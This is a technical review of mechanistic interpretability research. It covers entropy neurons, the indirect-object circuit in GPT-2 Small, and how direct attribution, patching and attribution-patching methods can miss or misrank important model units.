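The same three last-layer neurons had the highest ratio of weight length to LogitVar in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the LayerNorm-free model. Mean-ablating the three together on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens reduced entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1% in the original model, but changed neither in the LayerNorm-free model. The effect was weaker in the control than in the original, perhaps because fine-tuning had slightly shrunk the null space. Fine-tuning alone therefore explains some of the loss of function, but not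 all of it.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because a vector in the null space can hardly change the logits once the last step before them is linear. The experiment further shows that the neurons still wrote into that space after fine-tuning and had no other way to affect the output. It also reveals a weakness in the original clue: weights alone can suggest a function that a neuron no longer has. The three neurons kept their large weights and low LogitVar in a model where they did nothing, probably because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning gave weight decay little time to shrink those weights.

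The LayerNorm-free version of GPT-2 Medium was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53, against 2.86 in the original. The disabled neurons explain only part of the change. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the control model lowered its entropy to that of the LayerNorm-free model, but a gap of about 2% in loss remained. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, fits the general account less well. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating its top three neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

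### What a 0.1% change in loss means

GPT-2 Medium's loss on this kind of text is about 2.54, so 0.1% of that is roughly 0.0025. Removing LayerNorm from the whole model raised the loss by nearly 0.1, about forty times as much. By this standard, the three neurons contribute very little to prediction.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a small number, though. Suppose every logit *z_v* is multiplied by a factor τ, so that a smaller τ means lower confidence. If *y* is the right token, the entropy *H* and the loss *L* change with τ at the rates

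$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = -\tau\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\tau} = \mathbb{E}_p[z] - z_y,$$

where the average and variance of the logits use the model's own probabilities. If those probabilities match how often each token really comes next, *z_y* equals 𝔼ₚ[*z*] on average, and the average loss has no slope at τ = 1. A small change δ in τ then changes entropy by about δ·Var(*z*) but the average loss by only δ²·Var(*z*)/2. With δ = 0.06, entropy changes 33 times as much as the loss. The ratio in GPT-2 Medium was similar, although the neurons there rescale some predictions more than others. A neuron that keeps confidence near its best level will always look weak when an experimenter measures average loss.

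Averaging the loss also hides changes on individual words. In the last row of the table, the average loss differs by only 0.004, but the loss on individual words differs by 0.19 or 1.41, and the average size of the difference is 0.33. Stolfo and colleagues take the absolute change on each token before averaging, so this neuron would count as important by their total effect measure. The 0.1% from Baroni and colleagues appears to be a change in the average loss, in which increases and decreases cancel.

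Whether these neurons matter depends largely on the metric. They affect the model's confidence and the penalty on its confident mistakes, but they have little effect on average loss and almost none on which word is most likely. Logit difference, the usual metric in patching experiments, detects them but cannot distinguish a neuron that shrinks all the logits from one that specifically weakens the right answer. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to either check whether the other logit differences shrink in the same proportion or hold the LayerNorm scale fixed. Removing a unit with a large output vector also reduces this scale, which enlarges everything that remains, so LayerNorm is one source of self-repair.

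### Entropy neurons in newer models

Later studies have found entropy neurons in newer models, but the neurons' weights do not always look the same. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and three smaller models. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that wrote most into the null space had shorter output weights than other neurons, so a search for long output weights, the clue that started this line of research, would have missed them. The team selected neurons by LogitVar and null-space share alone.

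Researchers tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying from the prompt. They gave each model a false statement followed by its opening again, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the model repeated the prompt's answer, gave the one it had learned in training, or gave neither. Mean ablation of the entropy neurons changed the category of only 0.1% to 1% of answers, but in each model this was a larger effect than ablating at least 91 of 100 random sets of neurons had. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had been neither became copies of the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% under random ablation. Switches from the learned answer to the prompt's answer were more common than under random ablation in Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B but rarer in the other three models, so the evidence that entropy neurons hold back copying in favour of learned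 facts is mixed.

Reading these results as an effect of confidence has another problem. The models always output their most likely token, and in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which use RMSNorm, rescaling cannot change which token that is. Every changed answer in those two models must therefore have come from the neurons' small direct effects, which the entropy account leaves out.

The results also depended heavily on the replacement value. Setting Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons to their averages changed 0.5% of answers. Setting them to three standard deviations above average, or to the highest observed value if that was lower, changed 99.5%. In GPT-2, setting the neurons to their averages changed 0.3% of answers, and setting each to its most common value changed 93.8%. Such combinations of values may never occur naturally, and changing nearly every answer looks more like damaging the model than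 removing a function.

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, measured entropy directly in models that answer questions from a supplied text. Mean ablation of the 30 neurons with the lowest LogitVar in the last layer consistently lowered entropy in three models, while ablating 50 random neurons from that layer had almost no effect. Ablating the five strongest induction heads reduced the activity of the entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues had found this link on repeated text, and the new result extends it to more ordinary use. Ablating the heads also raised the entropy of the output, because they support the correct answer by another, stronger route. Measuring only the total effect of an induction head on entropy would therefore give the wrong sign for its effect through the entropy neurons. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that the route through the entropy neurons makes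 entropy a poor warning sign of invented answers, since a model can look uncertain when it has copied the right answer from the text.

These "null space" directions may also do more than the name suggests. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) studies Pythia-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, and defines the directions while holding the normalization scale fixed. If the directions matter by themselves, as its title claims, an entropy neuron could both rescale the logits and make small, specific changes to them. That would be consistent with the sizeable direct effects in Pythia and Gemma and the changed answers in Llama-3-8B.

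Developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions, which often changes its confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons are responsible. It used weight length and LogitVar to select ten neurons before this training and ten after, and found that the two sets overlapped heavily and had similar weights. It concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. However, the comparison covers only weights, and further training could change how strongly the same neurons fire. In the LayerNorm-free models, entropy neurons kept their weights but lost their effect, which is a reason to want an ablation before accepting the paper's conclusion.

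## Attention heads that work by redirecting other heads

Entropy neurons act indirectly, through the final normalization, and an attention head can act indirectly by changing which words a later head copies. The best-studied case comes from the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 Small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with either name first. Across 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The researchers traced this preference to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including four that work mainly by redirecting other heads.

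### How one head can redirect another

An attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The better the query at the current position matches the key at an earlier one, the more of that earlier position's value the head takes. In GPT-2 Small these vectors have 64 entries. If *q* is a head's query at the last token and *k* stands for its keys, the ratio of its attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" is

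$$\frac{a_{\text{Mary}}}{a_{\text{John}}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot(k_{\text{Mary}}-k_{\text{John}})}{\sqrt{64}}\right).$$

When an earlier head adds a vector to the residual stream at the last token, it changes *q* and therefore this ratio, even if the vector doesn't directly raise either name's logit.

Suppose a later head attends only to these two names and raises each name's logit by 4 times its attention to that name. With equal attention, the logit difference is 0. If an earlier head raises the exponent from 0 to 2, the attention weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the logit difference rises to about 3. The earlier head has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of about 3.

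### Tracing backward from the logits

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits with path patching, using corrupted sentences that contained three unrelated names. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 7.3 is head 3 of layer 7.

They first patched the path from each head at the last token to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three are the name movers. The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team passed the vectors of many name tokens through the heads' output weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, lower the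 logit of whichever name they attend to.

An earlier head could influence the name movers through their values, keys or queries. The values appeared to carry only the name at each position. "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before any name has repeated, so the key there probably holds little information about the answer. That left the query at the last token. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from each earlier head into these queries, four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) stood out. They named these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

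The S-inhibition heads give the second "John" an average of 51% of their attention, so the team patched paths into these heads' values at that position. The values mattered more than the keys, and the queries had no significant effect. This patching identified two kinds of head. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", which they can find because previous token heads have copied information about each word to the next position. Patching paths into the induction heads' keys identified two previous token heads.

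| Class | Heads | Position where they act | Where they mostly attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Mark the word after "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that "John" repeats, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | The same signal by another route |
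| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |

The remaining eight heads are backups for the name movers. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 act through the S-inhibition heads' keys and have less clear attention patterns than the others in their classes.

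Wang and colleagues also tested the early heads on sequences of random tokens that repeat once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to a token's earlier occurrence, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that occurrence. These heads therefore behave similarly outside the indirect object task. Head 0.10 was not among the top-ranked heads in this test.

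### Evidence for the S-inhibition heads

A search for direct effects alone would have missed the S-inhibition heads, because none of them is among the five heads with large direct effects on the logits. Their direct effect is not zero, though. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and repeated the search, the S-inhibition heads were among those that directly raised the logit difference.

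The main evidence is the drop in logit difference through the query path. The name movers' queries were the only artificial values in the last run of each path patch, so the drop must have come from a change in where the name movers attended.

The attention weights confirm this. When the team patched the paths from all four heads into the queries at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Since a name mover raises the logit of whichever name it attends to, this shift also explains the direction of the change in the output.

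These heads do little on their own because their effect depends on the state of other heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored one S-inhibition head at a time in a corrupted run, the logit difference changed by only −0.02 to +0.25. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads that controls the answer. They took 2,048 pairs of sentences that differed only in which name was repeated, and swapped the outputs of chosen heads at the last token. In GPT-2 Small, no single head or pair among the 144 heads switched the answer in more than 90% of cases, but one set of three did. In five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights, exactly one pair was enough. The division of work among heads therefore varies between models that do the task about equally well.

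### The position signal and the token signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" in two ways. A token signal would identify the name to avoid, and a position signal would identify the place to avoid, whatever name stood there. In ordinary sentences the two always agree, so Wang and colleagues made sentences in which they conflict. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the repeated name but moves its first occurrence, which inverts the position signal. Replacing both names with random ones keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. The team copied the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from such sentences into runs on the original ones, with these average logit differences:

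| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the logit difference favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary", and the name movers attended to the first "John". Damage to the model alone would probably have moved the logit difference toward zero.

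Wang and colleagues approximate the table with a sum,

$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

where *P* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and *T* is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted token signal. The position signal is thus more than twice as strong. The average error is about 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values lie above the formula, by 0.28 on average, and adding that constant would reduce the error to about 3%. The two signals therefore combine almost additively, with a small preference for "Mary" left over that depends on neither.

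To find the source of the position signal, the team then patched in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with altered positions. This caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they saw when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. The earlier heads therefore supply nearly all of the position signal and little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may take the token signal straight from the second "John", where the name is available.

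These experiments do not show what the position signal consists of. Wang and colleagues found that patching from sentences with longer openings left the logit difference at 3.57, which rules out absolute position. They expected the signal to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John". But swapping the names in the opening clause changes both that distance and which name comes before "and", so their data cannot separate the two.

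*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) investigated what the signal contains. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In layer 5, three of these directions mattered for the task, and all three seemed to respond to repeated words that had earlier stood next to "and". To test this, the team replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. The first set had new names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result of zeroing the outputs. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The signal that Wang and colleagues located is therefore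 mainly whether the repeated name stood before or after "and", not what they had guessed.

They also list checks they omitted for lack of time. For the duplicate token heads, they did not test whether the query and key weights detect matching tokens or whether the output weights copy position information. For the induction heads, they did not check the weights to confirm the copying or the match with previous token heads. The study does not explain how these heads produce a position signal instead of predicting a repeated word. It also does not explain the S-inhibition heads' own attention patterns.

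### What counts as a direct path

Wang and colleagues freeze only attention heads when they patch a path, so their "direct" paths, both between heads and from heads to the logits, may pass through MLPs. For example, the "direct" path from head 7.9 to the query of head 9.9 may run through the MLPs of layers 7 and 8.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, which studies year ranges, instead treats each MLP as a separate unit, so a direct path cannot pass through one. Under this rule, the main direct contributors to the logits are the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1. Six other heads bring in the starting year and act largely through the MLPs, which then favour later years. If the study had allowed direct paths to pass through MLPs, it would have counted these heads' effects through the MLPs as direct, and its explanation would have omitted the MLPs, which do the comparison.

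MLPs matter in the indirect object task too. The model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues replaced the output of any one MLP after the first with its average, but replacing all of them at once reduced the logit difference to −1.1. An MLP could therefore be essential to a connection that their diagram shows as a line between two heads.

The weights also show that the S-inhibition heads connect to a name mover, head 9.9, through a path that needs no MLP. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) splits each S-inhibition head's output matrix into 64 components that each write along a single direction, and measures how strongly each component feeds into the matrix that head 9.9 uses to match queries with keys. In each S-inhibition head, one component fed in far more strongly than the rest. In head 8.6, it was five standard deviations above the average. The calculation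 uses only the two heads' weights and leaves out everything between them.

Removing the strongest component generally reduced the gap between head 9.9's attention to the right name and to the first occurrence of the wrong one by 7–14%, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. Merullo and colleagues also replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a vector along its strongest component. Scaling the vector one way made head 9.9 attend less to the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it attend less to the second. The vector came from the weights and contained nothing that head 8.10 had taken from the sentence, so this direction can carry a position signal without information about the names. They got similar control by adding vectors from duplicate token head 3.0 at the position of either name. These results supply part of the evidence that Wang and colleagues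 had left out.

### Sentences in which both names repeat

If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

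Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied why the model still does fairly well when both names are repeated. The simplest version of the explanation predicts a worse result, because removing every repeated name would leave no candidate. In their version of the test, the logit difference was 2.12, which gives the right name 89% of the probability shared by the two names. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attended mostly to the second "John", while head 8.6 divided its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". When the team repeated the backward tracing, they found the same 26 heads, with added connections from the second "Mary" that worked against the right answer. The heads' roles therefore describe this case better than the three-step summary "find the names, remove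 the repeated ones, output the rest".

The same study shows a weakness in testing a circuit by running it alone, because the circuit can then give the right answers in a way the full model does not. With the rest of the model replaced by averages, the original circuit reached a logit difference of 2.72 on these sentences, higher than the intact model's. The test had cut the connections from the second "Mary", so the S-inhibition heads received only the signal to avoid "John". In sentences that mentioned Mary three times, the isolated circuit scored 3.17 and the full model 1.23.

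The path measurement, the change in attention and the failure on altered sentences are stronger evidence together than separately because each has a different weakness. Patching a query shows that the connection can change the output, but an unnatural query might just disrupt the name movers. The attention weights make that less likely because attention moved to the other name instead of scattering, but a shift in attention alone would not prove that the output depends on it. Both results also come from runs with artificial internal states. The altered sentences need no intervention, but many mechanisms that compare how often names occur would predict the same errors. An alternative explanation would have to account for the drop through this connection, the move toward "John" and the selective failure when "Mary" repeats.

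Predicting how to repair a failure is a harder test than predicting how to cause one, because many kinds of change can make a model worse. In their earlier paper, Merullo and colleagues found the same kind of circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, then studied a task in which the model must name the colour of one of three objects. The model always chose one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. About 78% of the most important heads were the same as in the indirect object task. The S-inhibition heads were also active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. When the team adjusted four middle-layer heads to make the circuit act more as it does in the indirect object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the earlier circuit.

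## Important units that search scores miss

Wang and colleagues could patch each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads in turn, but larger models have far too many units for that. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count about 2.7 billion neuron activations when DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B processes a 1,024-token prompt, and patching each one takes a separate forward pass. Researchers therefore give every unit a score that is quick to compute and run exact tests only on the units that score highest. These tests reveal which units scored too high, but they miss important units that scored too low to be tested.

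### Answer letters in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* used the direct effect as its search score because it takes little compute. Chinchilla answered multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D. For each head and MLP at the last token, the researchers projected the output onto the logit of the correct letter, subtracted the average over the four letters, and averaged the result over 128 prompts. The model has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP, so this gave 5,200 scores. 45 units (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect. The head with the largest direct effect, L40 H62 (head 62 of layer 40), is one of the "correct letter heads", which attend from the last token to the correct letter and raise its logit.

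The researchers then measured the total effects of these 45 units. They copied each unit's activity from a prompt with a different correct answer and recorded how much the logit of that answer's letter rose. The total effects were only loosely correlated with the direct effects. The layer 24 head with the large total effect is L24 H18.

The researchers used path patching to explain the effect of L24 H18. They patched the outputs of earlier units into the queries of the correct letter heads and measured how much those heads attended to the right letter. L24 H18 had the most notable and consistent effect. It attends from the last token to the end of the correct answer's text, and its output directs the correct letter heads to the matching letter. Like the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, it works mainly by changing where later heads attend.

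L24 H18 had a large enough direct effect to be on the list of 45 heads. L19 H51 and L26 H20, which also strongly affect the same queries and attend to the ends of the answer texts, were probably not on it. Of the heads on the list, the study names only L24 H18 and L28 H23 as drawing substantially on positions other than the opening words, the letters and the final tokens.

Some units could not have made the list under any cutoff, because they act at earlier positions and so have no direct effect on the prediction at the last token. These units are a large, diffuse set of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, that write information about each letter's identity at that letter's position. The correct letter heads then copy the information from there.

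When the researchers patched all 45 units together, they recovered most of the model's accuracy, but this doesn't show that the list is complete. They point out that denoising finds a cross-section of a circuit, which is a set of units that separates everything before it from everything after it. Units before the cross-section can be missing from the list without lowering the score.

The researchers considered removing units with low total effects from the list, but the measurements were too erratic. Across 1,024 prompts, L30 H26 had a median total effect of zero but a large effect on some prompts. When B was the correct answer, almost every unit had a negative total effect. The researchers suspected that other units were compensating for the patches, but did not test this. The two units with the largest direct effects had low total effects, and one of their guesses was that later layers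 weaken logits that are too strong.

### Early and late layers in reward models

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number for the answer's quality, which developers use to train chatbots. The number is the dot product of the final state at the last token with a fixed vector, plus a constant, so a unit's direct effect is the projection of its output onto that vector. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared this score with activation patching in two reward models of 8 billion parameters, Skywork and ArmoRM. For one pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, the leading units in Skywork were:

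| Rank | By direct attribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 31 MLP (5.60) | Layer 0 MLP (30.31) |
| 2 | Layer 30 MLP (1.90) | Layer 1 MLP (11.53) |
| 3 | Layer 29 MLP (0.91) | Layer 0 attention (6.09) |

In both Skywork and ArmoRM, the last MLP was among the top ten by direct attribution for at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers, for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. Nadaf also ranked all 64 attention and MLP layers by direct attribution and by patching. The correlations between the two rankings were between −0.45 and −0.07 in Skywork and between −0.28 and 0.13 in ArmoRM. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, because patching all 64 layers took about half an hour.

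Direct attribution clearly missed the first layer, but the patching result is poor evidence that this layer has a specific role in judging helpfulness. If its MLP only carried the difference between the two answers, replacing its output should move the reward by roughly the gap between their rewards. That gap averaged 6.4 for helpfulness pairs, but the patch moved the reward by 30.31. The patch probably pushed the reward far outside the range between the good answer's reward and the bad one's.

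This is unsurprising given how the patching works. Nadaf's software copies the activity at every position in one text to the same position in the other. After the two answers diverge, the model therefore combines the words of one answer with first-layer processing of unrelated words from the other. This seems closer to destroying the input than to changing its quality. Patching from a third answer that is as good as the first would test this. If the reward moved just as far, the effect would have nothing to do with helpfulness.

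The near-zero patching effects of the late MLPs are also suspect. Nadaf attributes them to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the loss. This cannot explain the result for the last MLP, because only the final normalization and the scoring vector come after it. A more likely cause is that the software overwrites only the positions that both texts have. The model computes the reward from the last token alone, and if the preferred answer is longer, that token keeps its original activity. Patching the last MLP would then have no effect, whatever that MLP contributes, so some of the disagreement between the two rankings may come from the software.

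*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports the kind of control missing here. For six tasks and five language models, it selected the heads and MLPs that scored highest on most examples of a task. Setting them to zero usually hurt performance on the task more than zeroing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. But zeroing the units selected for a different task did about as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points depending on the score used for selection. The comparison with random sets therefore doesn't show that the selected units serve that task in particular. The sets for different tasks shared most of their units, including many whole MLPs that the model needs for everything. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

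Patching an early unit can also mislead us about its role, even when it destroys nothing. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines prompts whose examples contradict each other. Restoring clean activity in an early head that registers the contradiction removes it, so the later heads have nothing left to resolve. Patching would therefore wrongly identify the early head as the one that resolves conflicts. For this reason, the study uses direct attribution to find the later heads, though that method would be wrong for finding the earlier ones.

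### Estimating a patch from its slope

Attribution patching is a cheap score that does include indirect effects. It uses the gradient, the rate at which an output measure *M* changes when a unit's activity *n* changes slightly, and multiplies it by the full change that a patch would make:

$$\hat I(n) = \bigl(n_{\text{corrupted}} - n_{\text{clean}}\bigr)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n_{\text{clean}}}.$$

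Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every unit at once. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the unit's activation, but it can be far off if the relationship is nonlinear.

Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which important units get low estimates. The first occurs when the response is flat near the clean activity. If a head already gives one position nearly all its attention, a slight change in its query barely alters the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though the full patch may move the attention elsewhere. This particularly affects units that redirect heads, since they act through queries. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for later steps fixes the problem, and takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

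Flatness can also help a search. In the small network with a backup, attribution patching gives unit A a score of −4, the same as path patching, because the backup does not respond to a slight change in B. Exact noising gives A a score of 0. An estimate that differs from exact patching can therefore better reflect how the intact network works.

The second problem arises when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has a direct effect of 2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true total, and the unit falls far down the ranking.

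The remedy for cancellation, GradDrop, recomputes the estimates once for each of the model's *L* layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then combines the sizes of the estimates:

$$\hat c(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl|\hat I_{\ell}(n)\bigr|\right],$$

where the average is over pairs of prompts and *Î_ℓ* is the estimate with layer *ℓ* blocked. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through just one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 2.0. Blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, which is why the formula divides by *L* − 1. Blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. The score is (2.0 + 10 × 0.02)/11 = 0.2. That it equals the true total is a coincidence of these numbers, but the unit is no longer near the bottom.

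Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using a prompt about Barcelona and Spain paired with one about Beijing and China. The three most important neurons it recovered had direct effects 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two ratios fit cancellation well, since a direct effect can be that much larger than the total only if something opposes it. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair usually don't cancel on another.

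Even with both remedies, some important units may stay hidden. To estimate an upper limit on how large their effects could be, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-scoring units and compare the results with and without each unit. This limit relies on the effects of separate units roughly adding up.

The basic approximation can be loose. In an earlier test, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the connections in a small model that completes documentation for computer code. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. Even so, on two of three tasks, attribution patching matched the circuits that people had found by hand better than an automated search with exact patching did. The method fails completely if the output measure *M* is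 the divergence between the patched and original predictions. That divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so every gradient is zero and every unit scores zero.

### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curvature of the response. If *δ* is the change in the unit's activity and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M*, the corrected estimate is

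$$\hat I_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta.$$

They found that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond, and that it has almost no correlation with curvature at the unit itself. This makes units that act indirectly harder to find. A unit's direct effect on a logit difference is linear apart from the final normalization, so nearly all the error is in the estimate of its indirect effect.

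The correction requires one extra backward pass per unit. It can overshoot when the change is large, so Zhang and Wang also split the change into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error on the five units with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
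| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for indirect objects in two of the models and makes little difference for facts. The fact prompts had a random token in place of one word, which may change activity too much for a few gradients to capture. The table also covers only units with large total effects, so it gives little evidence about units with smaller effects.

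Such errors can lower an important unit's rank in a search, as they did for head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues classed it as a previous token head, although Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head. Exact patching ranked it 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised it to 12th. Zhang and Wang also flag doubtful estimates by dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate. Head 4.11 scored 1.32, well above their threshold of 0.3. Dividing by the estimate is useful here because it makes the flag most sensitive for units that appear to do nothing. The flag would probably miss a unit in a completely flat region, where the curvature is also close to zero.

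*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimates with a sample of exact patches. Errors on the same prompt often have the same sign, so the team adds the median error in the sample to every unchecked estimate. This reduced the average error by 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. But adding the same amount to every unit does little to identify one that the search missed. Errors for a given unit also recur across prompts, and in a GPT-2 example, four units accounted for 80% of the error. When the team learned a separate correction for each unit from earlier prompts, the error in average effects on factual prompts fell by 75–79%. This second method can identify a unit that the search missed if someone has already measured that unit exactly on similar prompts.

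Good results from attribution patching on one model don't guarantee good results on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi compared attribution patching with exact patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the attention output of selected layers in the part of each model that generates movements. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.

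Attribution patching's worst errors in π0.5 came from direction changes. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, it estimated effects of 0.0002 to 0.0013, while exact patching found effects between −0.05 and −0.35. A search that relied on the estimates would have missed all four layers. Leaving out the direction changes raised the correlation between estimated and exact effects only to 0.097. The two models take in language through different kinds of attention, but they also differ in other ways, so the cause is unknown. Wulff and Cangelosi also used the estimates to choose which layers to patch exactly, so their comparison may leave out the layers whose effects attribution patching underestimated most.

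Refined gradient scores can also disagree with each other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares two methods, one that averages gradients along the path between the two inputs and one that replaces the gradient with a different rule for passing scores backward. Their scores for the same heads and MLPs had an average correlation of 0.36. The choice of method affected which units were selected more than the choice of task did. The two methods' selections for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical sets, while the first method's selections for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

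### Features behind a "next number" feature

All these searches measure effects on the model's output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, shows that a search can find different units when it measures effects on an intermediate unit instead. Samuel Marks and colleagues had used sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions, to trace how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. Their circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search using the same method, with that feature's activation as the target instead of the logit difference.

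The new search found features that the first had missed. Some in layer 0 respond to particular numbers, some in layer 1 to sequences of numbers in any order, and some in layer 2 to increasing sequences. A parallel chain starts with features for all commas and narrows to commas in lists of numbers. These findings also changed the interpretation of the layer 3 feature, which turned out to respond mainly to numerical sequences. Mueller labelled the features by hand, and the example covers one behaviour in a very small model.

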